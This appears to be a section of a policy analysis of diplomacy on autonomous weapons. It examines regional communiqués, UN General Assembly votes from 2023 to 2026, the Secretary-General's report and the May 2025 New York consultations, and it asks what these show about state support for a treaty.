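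ECOWAS and CARICOM governments have an interest in rules on autonomous weapons even if they have none to give up, because they expect to face these weapons in the hands of traffickers and armed groups. A state that doesn't build such weapons may also want to buy them later. A treaty would bind those future purchases, but the communiqués do not.

Treaty supporters also valued the meetings for their influence on later diplomacy. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) argued that Belén made political work outside the CCW normal, gave other regions a model and brought in Caribbean states that had no place in the Geneva forum. There is good evidence that Belén served as a model. The Freetown delegates cited both the Belén and CARICOM texts, and ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons* mentions further statements in 2023 from the Organization of American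 States and two Central American bodies. The meetings also influenced the Geneva talks, where a document from the expert group's August 2024 session (United Nations, 2024) cites the Freetown and Vienna texts. The group's Dutch chair told the Vienna conference that the earlier meetings had been "of immense value", according to the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*.

The evidence that the meetings recruited new supporters is weaker. CARICOM counted over 90 states in favour of a treaty in September 2023, Article 36 counted over 110 after Vienna, and Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) counted more than 120 a year later. But if adopting a regional communiqué is enough for a state to be counted, part of the increase comes from the communiqués themselves.

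Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names 12 of the 29 Belén participants among the CCW parties that joined the declaration in Geneva. Ten of the 12 had already pressed for a binding instrument in 2021, either as members of the Group of 13 or, in the case of Brazil, Chile and Mexico, jointly as a group of three. The other two, Colombia and the Dominican Republic, belonged to neither group. Argentina had belonged to the Group of 13 and attended Belén, but did not join the 2025 declaration. Sierra Leone was the only ECOWAS member to join, and it had also been in the Group of 13 from the start.

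The test is somewhat unfair to small states. Some may have disliked the draft text or had no delegate at the meeting, and more governments joined the statement over the following year. States outside the CCW could still join, however, and Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand associated themselves with the statement as observers. No CARICOM member did so in any capacity. If the Belén and Port of Spain meetings changed what Caribbean governments do, the change is more likely to appear in the General Assembly, where they all have a vote.

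## What do the General Assembly votes and the May 2025 consultations show about support for a treaty?

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, including the Caribbean states that never joined the CCW, and no member has a veto. A majority of the 193 can outvote Russia and the United States together, which is impossible in the CCW talks in Geneva. But the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations to governments, so it cannot make them take part in negotiations or sign a treaty. It can tell UN staff to write a report or organise a meeting, and it can open treaty negotiations to any state that wants to attend, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

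UN member states vote on each disarmament draft twice, first in the First Committee, which includes all 193 members, and a few weeks later in the full Assembly. The two totals usually differ a little, partly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

In October 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. The statement required no vote and assigned no work. In July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres used his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* to ask governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, with both prohibitions and regulations. By that autumn, Stop Killer Robots (2023) counted 100 states in favour of negotiating new law. A cross-regional group of states then drafted the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Stop Killer Robots described as building on the 70-state statement.

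| Resolution | Main request | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect views and report | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Two days of informal consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 80/57, December 2025 | CCW parties should work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

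Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 yes votes of December 2024 a record and a sign of "wide and growing" support. Most of the increase from 2023 came from higher turnout. In 2023, 167 members voted and 91% of them voted yes, while in 2024, 184 voted and 90% voted yes. The share voting yes was 93% in 2025. The First Committee totals fell over the same three years. These figures show no clear trend, and support was already near its maximum at the first vote.

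### What a yes vote committed a government to

The United States voted yes in November 2023 without supporting the start of treaty negotiations. UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023) records that its delegate was "pleased to support" the draft resolution but said "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". She also opposed any parallel process outside the CCW and recommended the draft articles that the United States and six allies had submitted there. The United States could hold these views and still vote yes because the resolution asked only for a report.

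China, by contrast, had told the Geneva talks that it would consider a binding ban on some autonomous weapons, yet it abstained on all three resolutions. Ranking the two countries' support for a treaty by their 2023 or 2024 votes would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Resolution 79/62 went slightly further than its predecessor by convening a meeting, but it did not open negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, this was because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed a negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) likewise blames a small number of "highly-militarised states" for narrowing the text.

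That is probably accurate about the drafting, but the United States had one vote and no veto, so Austria and its co-sponsors could have proposed a negotiating mandate and might well have won with a smaller majority. They preferred a broad majority and had a decent reason, because the GGE's mandate ran until 2026 and a text that every major military power rejected might have harmed the talks in Geneva. The bargain broke down in 2025, when the United States voted against the sponsors' text even though it included no new meeting.

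Another vote on 1 December 2025 suggests how much a resolution's wording affects its support. The Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The autonomous weapons resolution of the same day had only six votes against. The comparison is rough, because many governments rely on nuclear weapons or on an ally that has them, but more states tend to vote against a text when it asks for a real commitment.

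The closest the General Assembly came to voting on treaty talks was its separate vote on paragraph 3 of resolution 80/57, which asks CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records the Assembly's result as 138 for, 5 against and 14 abstaining. The paragraph received 26 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution, but 20 fewer members took part, so absence explains much of the gap. The paragraph sets no deadline and leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Three months before the vote, 42 states had said in Geneva that they were ready to move towards negotiations.

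Co-sponsorship is a slightly better sign of commitment than a vote. Austria and its co-sponsors numbered 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, including Palestine, which has no vote. In December 2024, 13 of CARICOM's 14 UN members and 14 of the 15 ECOWAS members voted yes, and none in either bloc voted no or abstained. This is weak evidence that the regional meetings changed anything, because so few states anywhere opposed the resolution. Only three CARICOM members co-sponsored either text (Antigua and Barbuda in 2024, Barbados in 2025, and Trinidad and Tobago in both years). From ECOWAS, Sierra Leone co-sponsored in both years and Cabo Verde in 2025.

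### How the main military powers voted

| State | 78/241 (2023) | 79/62 (2024) | 80/57 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes or did not vote |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

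For 2025, the United Nations summary names only the states that voted no or abstained. India and Britain are on neither list, so each either voted yes or was among the 16 members that cast no vote.

In 2023, Russia's delegate said that the sponsors wanted to move the subject from the CCW to the UN and had focused one-sidedly on risks. He argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators, and he ruled out both a treaty and a moratorium. Russia also said it would vote against paragraph 3 of the 2023 resolution, which invited the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry to submit their views.

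The American switch is the most important change in the table. The best clue to the reasons for it is the delegation's remarks on a companion resolution about military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but saw the new one as a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Objections to the UN's role would also apply to the autonomous weapons resolution.

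The US administration changed in January 2025, between the two votes, and the United States became more hostile to disarmament resolutions generally. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its main text on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote, as Reaching Critical Will recorded in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), but in 2025 the United States and Israel voted against it. The switch on autonomous weapons therefore reflects American policy towards the UN more than a new view of the weapons, since the United States had opposed a treaty all along.

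That same year, Israel switched from abstaining to voting against, and it also joined the United States in voting against the military AI resolution. This looks like alignment with Washington, though Israel had its own doubts about new rules.

India's position softened, and the texts of the resolutions explain only part of the change. India had always wanted the work to stay in the CCW, so it had less reason to oppose resolution 80/57, which created no forum in New York, than resolution 79/62, which did. But this difference cannot explain why India moved from opposition to abstention in 2024, when the Assembly convened the New York meeting through resolution 79/62.

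A less noticed group abstained in 2024, made up of Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, and five nearby states: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025. The other five may have objected more to the New York meeting than to rules on the weapons, but their governments also had an obvious interest in keeping their military options open. Argentina, once a member of the Group of 13, voted yes in 2024, according to the official UN roll call, and abstained in 2025.

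### The Secretary-General's report

Resolution 78/241 led to report A/79/88. On 1 February 2024, the UN's disarmament office asked all member and observer states for their views, and the report's annexes contain the replies it received by 25 May. There are 44 entries from member states, two of them joint, and one each from Palestine and the European Union. Human Rights Watch counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, probably including late replies that the office posted online.

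The summary at the front of the United Nations report does not show how many governments held each view. It attributes opinions to "many States" or "several States", or uses the phrase "the view was expressed", without names or numbers. For instance, it records that several states thought negotiations could begin without an agreed definition of the weapons. It also records the view that humanitarian concerns are not sufficient on their own to justify restrictions. Russia had argued much the same in the First Committee, but the summary does not show whether other governments agreed.

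Guterres presented his own conclusions separately from this summary. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of people as a moral line that no one should cross. These conclusions carry the authority of his office, but they do not show what governments agreed on, since the United States, Russia and India were among those that replied.

### Two days in New York

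Governments had disagreed since 2023 about whether talks in New York would complement the CCW or compete with it. To reassure states worried about competition, Resolution 79/62 required the consultations to proceed "in full complementarity" with the GGE and support its mandate, according to the paragraphs quoted by UNODA. The consultations could also take up matters that the GGE had not yet discussed in detail. Some states remained unconvinced. The paragraph that set the meeting in New York drew 21 abstentions, the most of any paragraph voted on separately and six more than the resolution as a whole.

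The consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025 drew 96 states, about half the UN's membership, so at least 70 of the 166 that had voted for the resolution did not attend. Absence need not mean indifference, since small missions have many meetings to cover, but the attendance suggests that the vote overstates how many states are actively engaged.

After the opening speeches, the chair of the GGE briefed delegates on the work in Geneva and UN officials introduced the Secretary-General's report. Five sessions followed on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and another on regional conferences. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*, delegates spent more time on human rights law, international criminal law and the spread of the technology than they do in Geneva. Many spoke in favour of the two-tier approach.

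Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers. China, India, Israel and the United States spoke after the GGE chair's briefing and did not speak again. Russia spoke there and once more, in the legal session. Britain and Turkey are not listed by name, although Australia spoke for a group of states. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ireland and Mexico contributed much of the discussion in the thematic sessions. The New York meeting widened the agenda, but the governments that treaty supporters most needed to persuade engaged mostly with the part about the Geneva talks.

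The security session drew 15 governments, more than any other thematic session, and began with briefings from the UN's disarmament research institute and its Office on Drugs and Crime. Kiribati and Egypt, which are not parties to the CCW, both spoke, and Kiribati also spoke on humanitarian questions and regional initiatives. Stop Killer Robots reports that many countries, particularly in the Global South, warned that autonomous weapons would spread quickly to armed groups, make it easier to start wars and worsen the imbalance between strong and weak armies. The ECOWAS and CARICOM meetings had raised the same concerns. At this UN meeting, states outside the CCW had the same standing as its parties, whereas in the GGE they can speak only as observers.

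Campaigners wanted the Assembly to hold another meeting and to set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but it did neither. Resolution 80/57 only "encourages States to conduct further exchanges", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the sponsors for not defining the form and purpose of these exchanges.

The wording on a treaty also became weaker. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations. The 2025 text refers to his calls to "commence" them, omits his deadline and adds his remark that the CCW's work "is moving in the right direction". It also urges more states to join the CCW. The sponsors had largely accepted what Russia and the United States asked for in 2023 on the choice of forum, but both states voted against the text.

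### The 2026 vote

In August 2026, four months before the deadline, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their appeal. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

That autumn the First Committee adopted a fourth resolution, with 163 votes in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in the first vote, in 2023.

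Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but the CCW's review conference ended that November without a firm commitment to binding rules, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The General Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, but none of its first three resolutions proposed doing so.
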